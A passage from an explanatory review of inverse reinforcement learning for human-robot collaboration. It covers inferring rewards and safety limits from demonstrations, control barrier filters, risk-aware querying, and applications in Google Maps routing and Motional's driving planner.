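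### People who are still learning what they like

Most IRL methods also assume that a person's policy stays the same throughout the recordings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer when the policy changes, using the example of a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which genres they enjoy. The service sees which films the person chooses but not how much they enjoy each one.

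The answer depends on how the person learns. Suppose we know only that they are a "no-regret" learner, which means that their average loss from not always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best by assuming that it is whatever the person chose last, and the observer's total loss will exceed the person's by at most one point. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option. For example, someone who soon starts watching only thrillers gives little evidence about whether they prefer comedies to documentaries.

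An observer can also recover those values from the Boltzmann-rational learner described earlier, whose estimates approach the true reward. The method chooses reward estimates that predict the share of all past choices that went to each option. It also sets the sum of the rewards to a fixed value, because the observer can't infer that sum from the choices.

Suppose a new carer picks either path with equal probability for the first 20 handovers, and then takes the detour 80% of the time. After 100 handovers, the share of detours is 74%, and the inferred difference between the weights is 1.05 instead of 1.39. After 1,000 handovers, the share is 79.4% and the difference is 1.35. The error from the early choices fades slowly, so this remedy requires a lot of observation.

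A user could check for this problem by inferring separate rewards from the earlier and later recordings. A clear difference between them would suggest that the person was learning, or that their preferences had changed. The guarantees assume a fixed true reward, so they don't cover a change in preferences. They are also purely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that real people learn in either of these two ways.

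### Something the robot cannot represent

Even a perfect model of human choice fails if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose the cup robot can measure time and distance from the table but not closeness to the face. When someone pushes its arm away from them, it has to explain the push using those two features, so it may conclude that they want the cup closer to the table. Ordinary Bayesian IRL doesn't prevent this, because it only compares the available explanations and doesn't check whether any of them is good.

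*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the robot infer β together with the weights. If some set of weights explains what the person does, β is high because the behaviour looks fairly rational under those weights. If β is low for every set of weights, the behaviour looks almost random to the robot, which suggests that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues call this use of β "situational confidence". They fix the length of the weight vector because the robot could not otherwise distinguish larger weights from a larger β.

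In a test of this idea, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

When participants tried to protect the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the correct weights. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own body, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every set of weights. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. Low confidence is a useful warning, but the robot can be highly confident even when it lacks the right features.

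A fourth test produced a false alarm. Participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. The mathematically best path drops straight to the table and then runs along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. As a result, a single demonstration did not clearly point to any feature, but all 12 together pointed to the correct one.

### Learning from a push

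A correction contains much less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to interpret it while moving. Bobu and colleagues estimate confidence from how efficiently the person pushed:

confidence = constant / (effort of the push² − least effort²)

The least effort is the effort of the weakest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Suppose a person's push has a squared effort of 10. If they push almost straight down towards the table, the weakest push with the same effect on table distance might have a squared effort of 9, a difference of 1. If they push mostly sideways, the weakest push might have a squared effort of only 2, a difference of 8. Confidence is then one-eighth as high, because most of the sideways push did not change the distance from the table and probably had another purpose.

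To calibrate the method, another 12 people each pushed the robot to correct a particular feature while the researchers varied which features the robot had. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). From these pushes, the researchers estimated how likely each level of confidence was with and without the feature. The robot could then adjust its weights in proportion to the probability that one of its features explained the push, whereas an ordinary method always makes the full adjustment.

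In the final study, 12 more participants corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot had no feature for the problem, the new method ended with significantly better weights than the ordinary one (p = 0.001) and changed them less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the relevant feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046).

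But they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. A robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it keeps doing what the person objected to. Bobu and colleagues suggest that ignoring such pushes may suit some assistive tasks, and that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification. Stopping seems better when a hot drink is near a person's face.

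The study was small, and its participants were 18 to 30 years old, mostly with technical backgrounds. The researchers also showed participants the path to teach the robot, so the study did not test unclear or changing preferences. The method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human choice, since either can make behaviour look random, so a user who sees low confidence knows that the robot has misunderstood something but not what it has misunderstood.

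Finding out takes human effort. Demonstrations from several starting positions can separate features that happened to coincide, such as distance from the laptop and distance from the body. Someone then has to identify the missing feature and give the robot a way to measure it. Starting with a very large set of features avoids some of this work, but it weakens the warning, because a flexible reward can fit almost any single push. It also leaves more weights for the demonstrations to determine, which brings back the ambiguity of the cup example.

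## How is the partner kept safe when the inference is wrong?

A robot can infer the wrong reward with high confidence, so its partner's safety shouldn't depend on the inference alone. One protection is to have one part of the program infer what the person wants or will do next, and another part enforce limits that the robot may not break, whatever reward it would gain. A wrong inference then wastes time or effort, but it causes harm only if the limits fail as well.

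### Predicting the person without trusting the prediction

*ARMCHAIR* (Caregnato-Neto, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for two mobile robots that help a person search an area. The area is a square 7 metres across, with four obstacles, up to four targets that someone should visit, and an exit. The search ends when the person reaches the exit. The person prefers one type of target and may leave others unvisited, but nobody tells the robots which ones.

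AIRL uses recordings of earlier searches to learn a policy that imitates the person, and the robots use this policy to predict the person's most likely route to the exit. A planner then decides which robot should visit the targets that the person seems likely to skip. The planner uses model predictive control, which means that it computes paths for the rest of the search, has the robots follow them for one second, and then computes new paths from everyone's new position.

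Every path must satisfy hard constraints. The robots must stay clear of the obstacles, the person and each other. They must also stay in radio contact, with at least one robot within about 4 metres of the person. The planner looks for the path that best balances targets and effort, but only among paths that meet all these constraints, so it can't accept a path through the person for the sake of more targets.

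To allow for wrong predictions, Caregnato-Neto and colleagues enlarge the area around the person that the robots must avoid, so that it covers any direction the person might move in the next second. They shrink the permitted radio range to match. Both limits hold for that second whichever way the person turns, but they depend on the person's speed, which the system assumes is constant.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in each of two layouts, one with the targets spread out and one with them close together. They compared ARMCHAIR with a planner that made a single plan at the start, and with a person working alone. The table gives averages per simulation.

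| | Collisions, targets spread out | Targets visited | Collisions, targets grouped | Targets visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMCHAIR | 0.001 | 4.0 | 0.013 | 3.44 |
| Single plan | 0.58 | 4.0 | 0.004 | 2.38 |
| Person alone | – | 2.7 | – | 2.39 |

When the targets were spread out, replanning reduced collisions from about 580 in 1,000 runs to one. The single plan also led to an average of 0.43 visits per run to targets that another team member had already covered. ARMCHAIR had no such visits and never lost radio contact in either layout.

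When the targets were close together, ARMCHAIR had 13 collisions and the single plan had 4. The single plan relied on an initial prediction that the person would visit every target, so its robots only maintained radio contact, usually at a distance. They did not react when the person left early, and the team visited no more targets than the person would have alone. ARMCHAIR's robots reacted by going to the remaining targets while the person was still nearby. A test that counted only collisions would therefore favour robots that don't help.

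ARMCHAIR's collisions happened when an unexpected move by the person left no path that satisfied every constraint. The robots then stop until such a path exists again. Caregnato-Neto and colleagues count it as a collision if the person then enters a stopped robot's grid square, although a real person would probably walk around it. Stopping isn't right for every robot. A robot feeding a patient may need to pull the spoon back if the patient leans towards it. The researchers also have not proved recursive feasibility, the property that a safe plan now guarantees another safe plan at the next step.

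The "human" in these tests was a program that moved one square at a time, regardless of where the robots were. AIRL needed 8,000 of its trajectories for training, compared with the 40 recordings of human pairs that Dec-AIRL used on the onion line. The learned model is valid only for the person who provided the recordings. The simulations show that hard limits and frequent replanning can contain the effects of a wrong prediction, but not how often a real person would leave the robots without a safe path.

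### Inferring limits from what people never do

ARMCHAIR's designers wrote its limits by hand. A minimum distance is easy to write down, but a carer may also know never to carry a hot drink over someone's lap or reach across a person who startles easily. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such limits from demonstrations.

An ordinary reward is a poor way to express "never", because other rewards can outweigh any penalty. Saving time did so when the cup robot's detour grew to 5 seconds. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley dissertation, makes the general point that optimising reward alone can fail to capture hard requirements such as safety. A hard constraint instead forbids the robot from taking action a in state s whenever a function c(s, a) is above zero.

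*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) adapts the maximum-entropy model to infer limits on behavior from demonstrations. The algorithm is given the reward and has to find the limits. A trajectory that breaks a limit gets a probability of zero, and the permitted trajectories share its probability in proportion to their own. The best set of limits is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

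Suppose the cup robot knows only that each second costs 1 point. The short path takes 1 second and the detour takes 2, so the model predicts a detour 27% of the time. If all ten recordings show detours, their probability is 0.27¹⁰, or about 2 in a million. With a limit that forbids the short path, their probability is 1, which is about 500,000 times as high.

In the original recordings, however, two of the ten people took the short path. A limit that forbids this path would give those two recordings a probability of zero, so the method would reject the limit. A single lapse is enough to rule out a hard limit, so these methods usually require demonstrations that are all safe.

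### Why absence is weak evidence

When people don't do something, the reason usually has nothing to do with safety. Suppose there are 50 equally quick routes across a room, and each of ten recordings uses a different one. Forbidding one unused route makes the recordings 1.2 times as probable, while forbidding all 40 makes them nearly 10 million times as probable, even though there may be nothing wrong with any of those routes. An algorithm that only maximised the probability of the recordings would therefore forbid everything absent from them.

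The evidence is stronger if the unused route was tempting. If one of the 50 routes is worth 3 points more than the others and nobody takes it, forbidding that route alone makes the recordings about 31 times as probable. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, which starts with no limits and repeatedly forbids the state and action whose removal most raises the probability of the recordings. It therefore begins with the most tempting actions that people declined, and it needs a stopping rule so that it doesn't go on to forbid actions that people simply didn't happen to use.

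The reward determines how tempting an action was, so the algorithm needs the reward in advance. If a person avoided the quick route because of a draught, an algorithm whose reward covers only time would wrongly infer a safety limit. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes learning the reward and the limits together. The method sorts demonstrations into groups, infers separate reward weights for each group by maximum-entropy IRL, and looks for limits that all the groups share. If patient and hurried carers both avoid a path, a limit is a better explanation than a preference for going slowly.

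### A limit learned without unsafe examples

The most direct evidence for a limit would come from recordings of people breaking it, but nobody should have to spill hot coffee on a patient to provide them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the missing examples in a learned simulation instead. Their method, CF-KKT, has four steps:

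1. Train a network on the demonstrations to predict how each action changes the state.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter its actions at random, and use the network to predict the result.
3. Compare the reward of the altered version with that of the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come afterwards.
4. If the altered version earns more, treat it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

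Step 4 assumes that the demonstrator always finds the best permitted behaviour. If an alternative earned more reward without breaking a limit, the demonstrator would have chosen it. Any alternative that earns more must therefore break a limit at some point.

The method combines these examples with information from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations that hold at the best solution to a problem with limits. If someone could gain more reward by crossing a limit, the direction in which reward rises suggests where that limit lies.

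Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated mazes with invisible obstacles. They compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. Each method drew a map of the obstacles, which a planner then used to find a path to the goal. The table shows the share of time steps that these paths spent inside a real obstacle.

| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Planner with the true map |
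|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Even the true map did not prevent every violation, because the steering program cut corners. In five harder tasks with simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. In one of these tasks, where a four-legged robot had to avoid a forbidden area, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps. If the forbidden area were a person, 15 would still be far too many.

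The method can work with much less data if an engineer knows the form of the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version in which the boundary was known to be straight and only its position had to be learned. From a single demonstration by a simulated runner, it placed the boundary at −2.98, when the true value was −3. For the four-legged robot, it placed the boundary at −2.05 instead of −3, which was too cautious. ICSDICE placed that boundary at −3.99, which would have allowed the robot well into the forbidden area.

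The demonstrators were programs trained to obey the hidden limits, whereas people often overlook a better option. If a carer hasn't noticed a safe shortcut, the proof in step 4 doesn't apply, and the robot may learn to avoid the shortcut as if it were dangerous, which wastes time but harms nobody. An error in the network that predicts movement can be worse, because it can hide a dangerous alternative. Zhang and colleagues list dependence on this network as a limitation, along with the need to know the reward in advance.

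### A limit belongs to the body that demonstrated it

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that these methods learn a larger set of states to avoid than one would expect. A driver who avoids trees also avoids every position and speed from which a crash would be inevitable. They prove that an idealised version of the method recovers this whole set, which engineers call a backward reachable tube, rather than only the locations of the trees.

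The proof starts from the fact that a driver who never crashes also never enters a state from which a crash is inevitable. A rule against crashing and a rule against entering such states therefore produce the same best behaviour, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish between them.

The larger set depends on who gave the demonstration. Suppose a carer can stop a moving hand within 10 centimetres, but a robot arm at the same speed needs 50. The demonstrations may include hands moving at that speed 15 centimetres from someone's face, because the carer can still stop in time. A robot that learned its limit from those demonstrations would treat the same situation as safe and hit the person. If the robot could stop in a shorter distance than the carer, it would learn to be more cautious than necessary.

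The learned limit helps a robot that moves as the demonstrator does, because it marks the last point at which the robot can still avoid an accident. For any other robot, an engineer has to separate the danger from the demonstrator's ability to avoid it, and the recordings alone aren't enough to do that.

A robot may also obey a learned limit perfectly and still be unsafe because the limit is incomplete. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) inferred driving limits from drone recordings of real traffic and tested them on recordings from two other datasets. The planned paths never broke the learned limits, but they broke a separate, hand-written collision limit at rates of 4.6% and 4.7%.

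### Braking before the boundary

A control barrier function tells a robot how quickly it may approach a limit. It gives each state a number h(s), which is zero or positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is in danger. The robot must start with h at zero or above. From then on, each action has to satisfy

(h(s′) − h(s)) / Δt + αh(s) ≥ 0

where s′ is the next state, Δt is the time between steps and α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall, but the permitted rate shrinks as h gets closer to zero.

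For the cup robot, let h be the distance from the person's face minus 20 centimetres, and let α be 1 per second. At 50 centimetres, h is 30, and the robot may approach at up to 30 centimetres per second. At 30 centimetres, h is 10, and the maximum speed is 10 centimetres per second. At 20 centimetres, the robot may not come any closer. With ten steps a second, h keeps at least 90% of its value at each step, so it never becomes negative.

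Engineers can use this condition as a filter between the learned policy and the motors. At each step, the filter leaves a permitted action unchanged and replaces any other with the closest permitted one. If the policy sets the arm's approach speed to 50 centimetres per second and the limit is 30, the arm moves at 30.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the standard theorem. If h is a valid barrier function for the system and every action satisfies the barrier condition, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The theorem doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds however badly the robot has misunderstood what the person wants.

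The guarantee depends on how everything moves, including the person. If someone leans towards the cup at 20 centimetres per second when h is 10, the robot has to retreat at 10 centimetres per second to satisfy the condition. If there is a wall behind the robot, there may be no permitted action, but the theorem assumes that one always exists.

### Barriers as a penalty and as a filter

In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) combined a control barrier function with AIRL. They first trained a network to give positive values to states in the demonstrations and negative values to 1,024 states close to an obstacle. A program generated the states near the obstacle, so no one had to demonstrate anything dangerous. They then trained a policy with AIRL and continued its training with a penalty for actions that broke the barrier condition.

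The policies were tested on a simulated racing car and a simulated drone, both of which had to reach a goal among moving obstacles. The table gives the average number of collisions per run over 100 runs.

| Task | AIRL | AIRL with barrier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 8 obstacles | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Car, 16 obstacles | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Drone, 32 obstacles | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The policies reached the goal about as often with the penalty as without it, so they did not gain safety by standing still. But the collision rates remained high. The penalty is only one term in the training objective, and progress towards the goal can outweigh it, so this kind of training loses the theorem's guarantee. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to this trade-off and suggest adding a separate safety shield.

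Yang and Sibai keep the filter and learn the barrier from demonstrations. Their method starts with a controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. A network learns to distinguish the states this controller reaches from the states experts reach, and the differences suggest what the experts were avoiding. The method then filters the controller using the current estimate of what to avoid, compares it with the experts again, and repeats. Finally, it trains the barrier on states the network has labelled safe or unsafe.

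Yang and Sibai trained a second barrier on the correct labels to find out how much the learned labels matter. The table shows how often the system still entered a forbidden state with each filter.

| Simulated task | Learned labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 0% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% |

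Learned labels worked nearly as well as correct ones in the three simpler tasks but much worse for the quadrotor, a small aircraft with six state variables. Part of the difference came from a shortcut that speeds up training, and without it the quadrotor's rate fell to 9.3%. Even correct labels did not bring the rate to zero, because a neural network only approximates a valid barrier and the theorem does not cover approximations.

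The learned barrier also depends on which places the experts visited. In the first task, the experts stayed near the obstacle, and the network marked distant empty space as unsafe. A robot trained on recordings of seated patients might similarly refuse to work with someone who stands up. Yang and Sibai's method also requires the equations of motion, which an engineer can supply for a robot arm but not for a person.

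### How badly could the policy do?

Barriers deal with danger but don't tell the robot whether it has understood the task. Bayesian IRL can help with that, because it gives a probability to every reward that might explain the demonstrations. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use these probabilities to estimate how much the robot's policy could lose. For any possible reward R, the loss of a policy π is

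loss = value of the best policy for R − value of π under R

The robot draws many rewards from the posterior and computes the loss under each one. It then takes a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th. This percentile is called the value at risk, a term from finance.

Suppose the cup robot plans to take the short path in the room where the detour takes 5 seconds. Of 100 sampled rewards, 90 give time a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of 2.39, so the short path is best and the loss is zero. The other 10 give time a weight of 0 and closeness a weight of 1.39, so the detour is better by 1.39 points. The 95th percentile loss is therefore 1.39, which shows that a plausible person would clearly object to the short path. The average loss is only 0.14, which could hide this.

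Because the samples are random, Brown and colleagues add a margin to obtain a high-confidence limit. With 100 independent samples, 95% confidence about the 95th percentile requires using the 99th smallest loss. This limit can still miss rare losses. If the short path had a positive loss under only one of the 100 sampled rewards, the 99th smallest loss would be zero.

### When to ask for another demonstration

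The robot can use the limit to decide when to ask for help and when to stop asking. It computes the value at risk for each situation it might start in and asks the person what to do in the situation with the highest value at risk. It adds the answer to the demonstrations, infers the rewards again and repeats until the value at risk is below a chosen threshold for every starting situation. If the threshold is 5% of the best achievable value, the robot can report with high confidence that its policy comes within 5% of the best.

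In earlier methods, the robot asked about the states where it was least certain what the person would do. This can waste questions on details that don't affect what the robot should do. In one of Brown and colleagues' grid examples, a robot is unsure how bad the blue squares are, but it can't avoid them from any of the starting points on the right. With an uncertainty-based method, the robot still asks about a state next to a blue square, whereas with the risk-based method it asks about a yellow square, where the answer could change its route.

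In one set of grids with a barrier, random questions needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-based ones to bring the worst loss almost to zero. The robot can also show the person what it plans to do and ask which parts are good and which are bad. An earlier method for choosing such examples learned more from each one but took 866 seconds to choose it, which is longer than most people would wait. The risk-based method took 0.01 seconds.

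Brown and colleagues then used the method to teach a robot to set a table. If a demonstrator puts a vase in the middle of the table, the robot can't tell whether it belongs in the middle, next to the cup or anywhere at all. To find out, the robot considers 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asks for a demonstration in the one with the highest risk. In 100 trials with simulated demonstrations, it made smaller errors than a robot that asked about random arrangements. The estimated limit on its error stayed above the actual worst error and came closer to it as demonstrations accumulated. The researchers then checked the learned preferences on a real robot arm.

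These results depend on the robot having the right model of the demonstrator, which it did in the simulated trials. If the robot has no feature for what the person cares about, as in the coffee experiment by Bobu and colleagues, every reward it samples may be wrong in the same way. It could then calculate a very small loss and stop asking questions. The limit also depends on the extremes of the posterior, which fast approximations such as the one by Bajgar and colleagues capture less accurately than the centre.

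The loss is also measured in inferred reward, not in injuries. A policy within 5% of the best possible total reward may still occasionally bump into someone if the sampled rewards penalize collisions only slightly.

### When the person steps in

A person can also protect themselves by stopping the robot, but only if they can tell when it has made a mistake. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, studied people who supervise several robots at once. A robot may brake or turn at the last safe moment, but a supervisor who underestimates its agility will think it has failed to detect the obstacle and step in. These false alarms take attention away from the robots that are in trouble.

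To reduce false alarms, the robots learn where the supervisor starts to worry. The supervisor first watches robots drive towards obstacles and marks when they would intervene. An algorithm compares these moments with a set of possible boundaries, each calculated for a robot with a different turning ability, and picks the best fit. The robots then turn away at this boundary instead of their own.

For an ideal supervisor, this guarantees no false alarms. If the robot always turns at the boundary when it has seen an obstacle, a robot that crosses the boundary must have missed the obstacle. The guarantee holds only if the supervisor always intervenes at exactly the same boundary and the robot has learned that boundary exactly.

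Twelve people tested the idea in a simulation where each robot had a 20% chance of missing an obstacle. Boundaries calculated from the robots' real turning ability produced an average of 12.5 false alarms per trial, while the learned boundaries produced 7.3, a significant reduction (p = 0.0328). A third group of robots treated every obstacle as twice its real size and produced 4.7 false alarms, which was not significantly different from the result with the learned boundaries. Participants showed no clear preference between these two methods, and the learned boundaries did not significantly increase their trust in the robots.

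The learned boundary usually allowed shorter detours than the wide margin, which could matter in a narrow corridor. Where there is plenty of room, a wide margin gives a similar benefit without any inference that could go wrong.

When a person and a robot control a machine together, the robot can also communicate through touch. In a user study for the Berkeley dissertation, force feedback through the controls let people feel what the robot was trying to do and push against it. The feedback increased their sense of control and improved safety, even when the robot had learned the task imperfectly.

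### What each guarantee requires

These methods protect against different errors, and a robot could combine several of them. The table lists each method's guarantee and the assumptions it depends on.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with hard limits | No planned path breaks a limit in the next step | Correct positions, the person's speed is known, and a permitted path exists |
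| Limits inferred from demonstrations | A better-paying alternative that the demonstrator declined breaks a limit | Optimal demonstrator, known reward and correct model of movement |
| Barrier used as a filter | The robot stays in the safe set | Valid barrier, correct model of movement, and a permitted action always exists |
| Barrier used as a training penalty | None | – |
| Bayesian limit on loss | The loss is below the limit for a chosen share of plausible rewards | Correct features and model of human choice, and accurate samples |
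| Learned supervisor boundary | An ideal supervisor never raises a false alarm | Consistent supervisor and an exact estimate of the boundary |

When the inferred reward is completely wrong, only the planner's hard limits and the barrier filter protect the partner, and only if people wrote the limits or otherwise know them to be correct. If the robot learns a limit from demonstrations, an error in its model of the demonstrator can affect safety again. The Bayesian limit and the supervisor's boundary are instead useful for deciding when the robot should ask for help and for making its mistakes easier to notice.

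For the cup robot, an engineer could set a fixed minimum distance from the face and a maximum speed near it, and let learned limits make the robot more cautious but never less. A wrong inference could then make the robot slow or unhelpful without removing the basic protection. However, each limit rules out some paths, so too many could leave a robot holding a hot drink beside someone with no safe way to move.

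## What has happened when these methods were used outside the laboratory?

Google has used IRL to suggest routes in Google Maps, and Motional, a self-driving car company, has used it to control the speed of cars on public roads in Las Vegas. Both systems learned from recordings of many people, and neither learns about individuals during use.

### Learning what travellers want from a route

When people choose a route, they care about tolls, hills, road surfaces and safety as well as travel time, and someone on a moped may weigh these differently from someone in a car. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred these trade-offs from 110 million trips and kept another 10 million for testing. The trips came from two weeks of de-identified navigation records. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and passed through about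 100 road segments.

In their model, each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto the next one. The worldwide network has about 200 million states, compared with 96 for the onion sorter. Every segment has a negative reward, and these rewards stop when the traveller arrives.

Learning a reward has a clear advantage over copying behaviour in this task. Which turns are sensible depends on the destination, so a cloned policy would need a different set of turn probabilities for every destination. The learned reward for a road segment stays the same wherever the traveller is going. Google can therefore calculate all the rewards in advance, store them, and use an ordinary route search when someone asks for directions.

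The network was too large to train on as a whole, so Barnes and colleagues divided it into regions and learned a separate reward for each. This also captured local habits. A reward learned in one region was less accurate in others.

### Careful planning nearby, cheap planning further off

As in most IRL, replanning after every change to the reward is the slowest step. Maximum-entropy IRL must account for every possible route to the destination. It does this in sweeps through the network, and each sweep carries information only one segment further from the destination. Finding only the best route takes much less computation, because Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, can find it from every segment in a single run.

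Receding-horizon inverse planning (RHIP) combines the two. For each recorded trip, it does the following:

1. Find the best route to the destination from every segment, using the current reward.
2. Starting from those values, make H sweeps of the maximum-entropy calculation to get a probability for each turn.
3. Predict where a traveller would go from each point on the recorded trip, using these probabilities for the first H turns and the best route after that.
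4. Adjust the reward to bring the prediction closer to the recording.

H is called the horizon. In the earlier example, a driver has three equally good routes, two of which share a road before they split. If they split within H turns, RHIP counts both routes and gives the shared road two-thirds of the probability. If they split later, it counts only one of them and gives the shared road half. RHIP is the same as maximum-entropy IRL when the horizon is unlimited, and it uses the same model of choice as Bayesian IRL when the horizon is one.

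A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes in the tests, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, comparing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest.

A limited horizon also avoids a failure that can occur when the penalty for each road segment is too small. Maximum entropy gives some probability to wandering routes, and the number of possible routes grows with their length. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads and each segment has a reward of r. One more segment doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by exp(r). The total weight shrinks only if 2exp(r) is less than 1, so r must be below −0.69. If r is higher than that, the model predicts a driver who never arrives. Barnes and colleagues prove that RHIP can't fail this way as long as its horizon is finite.

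Simplifying the road network, mainly by merging segments where the driver had no choice of turn, sped up training by another factor of 2.7. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

### How much closer were the routes?

The main test was how often the suggested route exactly matched the traveller's route. Because worldwide training took a lot of computation, Barnes and colleagues compared most methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham.

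| Method | Driving, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas | Driving, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% | – |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, largest reward model | 50.1% | 54.9% | – |
| RHIP, largest reward model | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

Google's announcement, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), reports relative improvements over the hand-tuned baseline of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. In absolute terms, the worldwide match rate for driving rose by almost 7 percentage points, and about half of all trips still differed from the suggested route. The announcement describes both gains as global, but the two-wheeler figure comes from the nine areas because worldwide data were not available. In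 the cities that Barnes and colleagues show on a map, the benefit ranged from 3% to 43%.

An exact match is a strict test because one different turn counts as a failure. The average overlap between suggested and actual routes rose from 0.69 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of the gain came from a larger reward model rather than the new way of planning. The largest model combines a neural network with a separate parameter for every connection in the road network, for 360 million parameters in total. With this kind of reward model, the next-best IRL method was only about 0.2 percentage points behind RHIP for both driving and two-wheelers (p = 0.051 and p = 0.122), so RHIP's main advantage over maximum entropy is speed.

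Everyone in the recordings was using navigation at the time, so some people probably took a route because the app suggested it. A match with their route is therefore weaker evidence that the reward describes what they wanted.

### Preferences and map errors

Because each connection has its own number, engineers can look for places where the learned reward differs most from the old one. One was in Nottingham, where the map treated a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps had been sending drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed and people regularly drove through, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for that road. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open to cars even though flexible posts stood across one stretch, and the model learned a large penalty for that stretch.

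The model was correcting an error in the map, not learning that drivers in Nottingham like gates, so neither number measures a preference. An error about people's options can look like a preference, as with the chair in the cup example. Here the mistake led to better routes, but the adjustment applies only to one road and would be wrong if the owner started closing the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will inevitably learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

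There is less evidence about real use than about matching recorded trips. Barnes reports "intuitive wins" in live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new version and others get the old one. The announcement doesn't give the size of the effect, or show whether people arrived sooner or were happier with their routes. The Decoder, a technology news site, commented that Google still needed extensive user testing to show that the method consistently produced better routes. We know that Google had tried the learned rewards with live users by 2023, but not how widely it has used them since.

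Everyone in a region shares the same reward, although The Decoder also described the new suggestions as more personalised. Barnes and colleagues list personalisation as future work. A shared reward limits how accurate the suggestions can be. If 60% of riders avoid a steep hill and 40% take it, a single suggestion can match at most 60% of them.

### Choosing from a shortlist of movements

Barnes and colleagues considered a simpler design, in which the learned reward would only rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already offered. They rejected it because the route people took was often not among them. Motional's cars do use a shortlist, which makes each decision simpler and lets engineers remove dangerous options before the learned reward scores them.

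The first version, DriveIRL, dates from 2022. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, describe how it works:

1. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go.
2. A generator produces a set of candidate trajectories for the next few seconds. Each one moves the car smoothly to one of several fixed distances ahead.
3. An optional safety filter removes candidates that are likely to cause a collision.
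4. A second network, the scorer, gives each remaining candidate a score for how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The scorer is the learned reward. Tomov and colleagues trained it on 1,360 hours of expert driving, using the maximum-entropy formula with a sum over the shortlist instead of every possible trajectory. Among the candidates that would not have hit anyone, the program finds the one closest to what an expert driver did in the same situation. It then adjusts the network to make that candidate more probable. Because it uses the shortlist, the program doesn't have to plan again after every change to the reward.

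The generator was the weak point because it used the same target distances in every situation, which made most candidates accelerate or brake too much. Sometimes all of them were unsuitable, so the scorer could only pick the least bad one. The safety filter could make this worse by removing so many candidates that only harsh braking was left.

### Searching for better candidates

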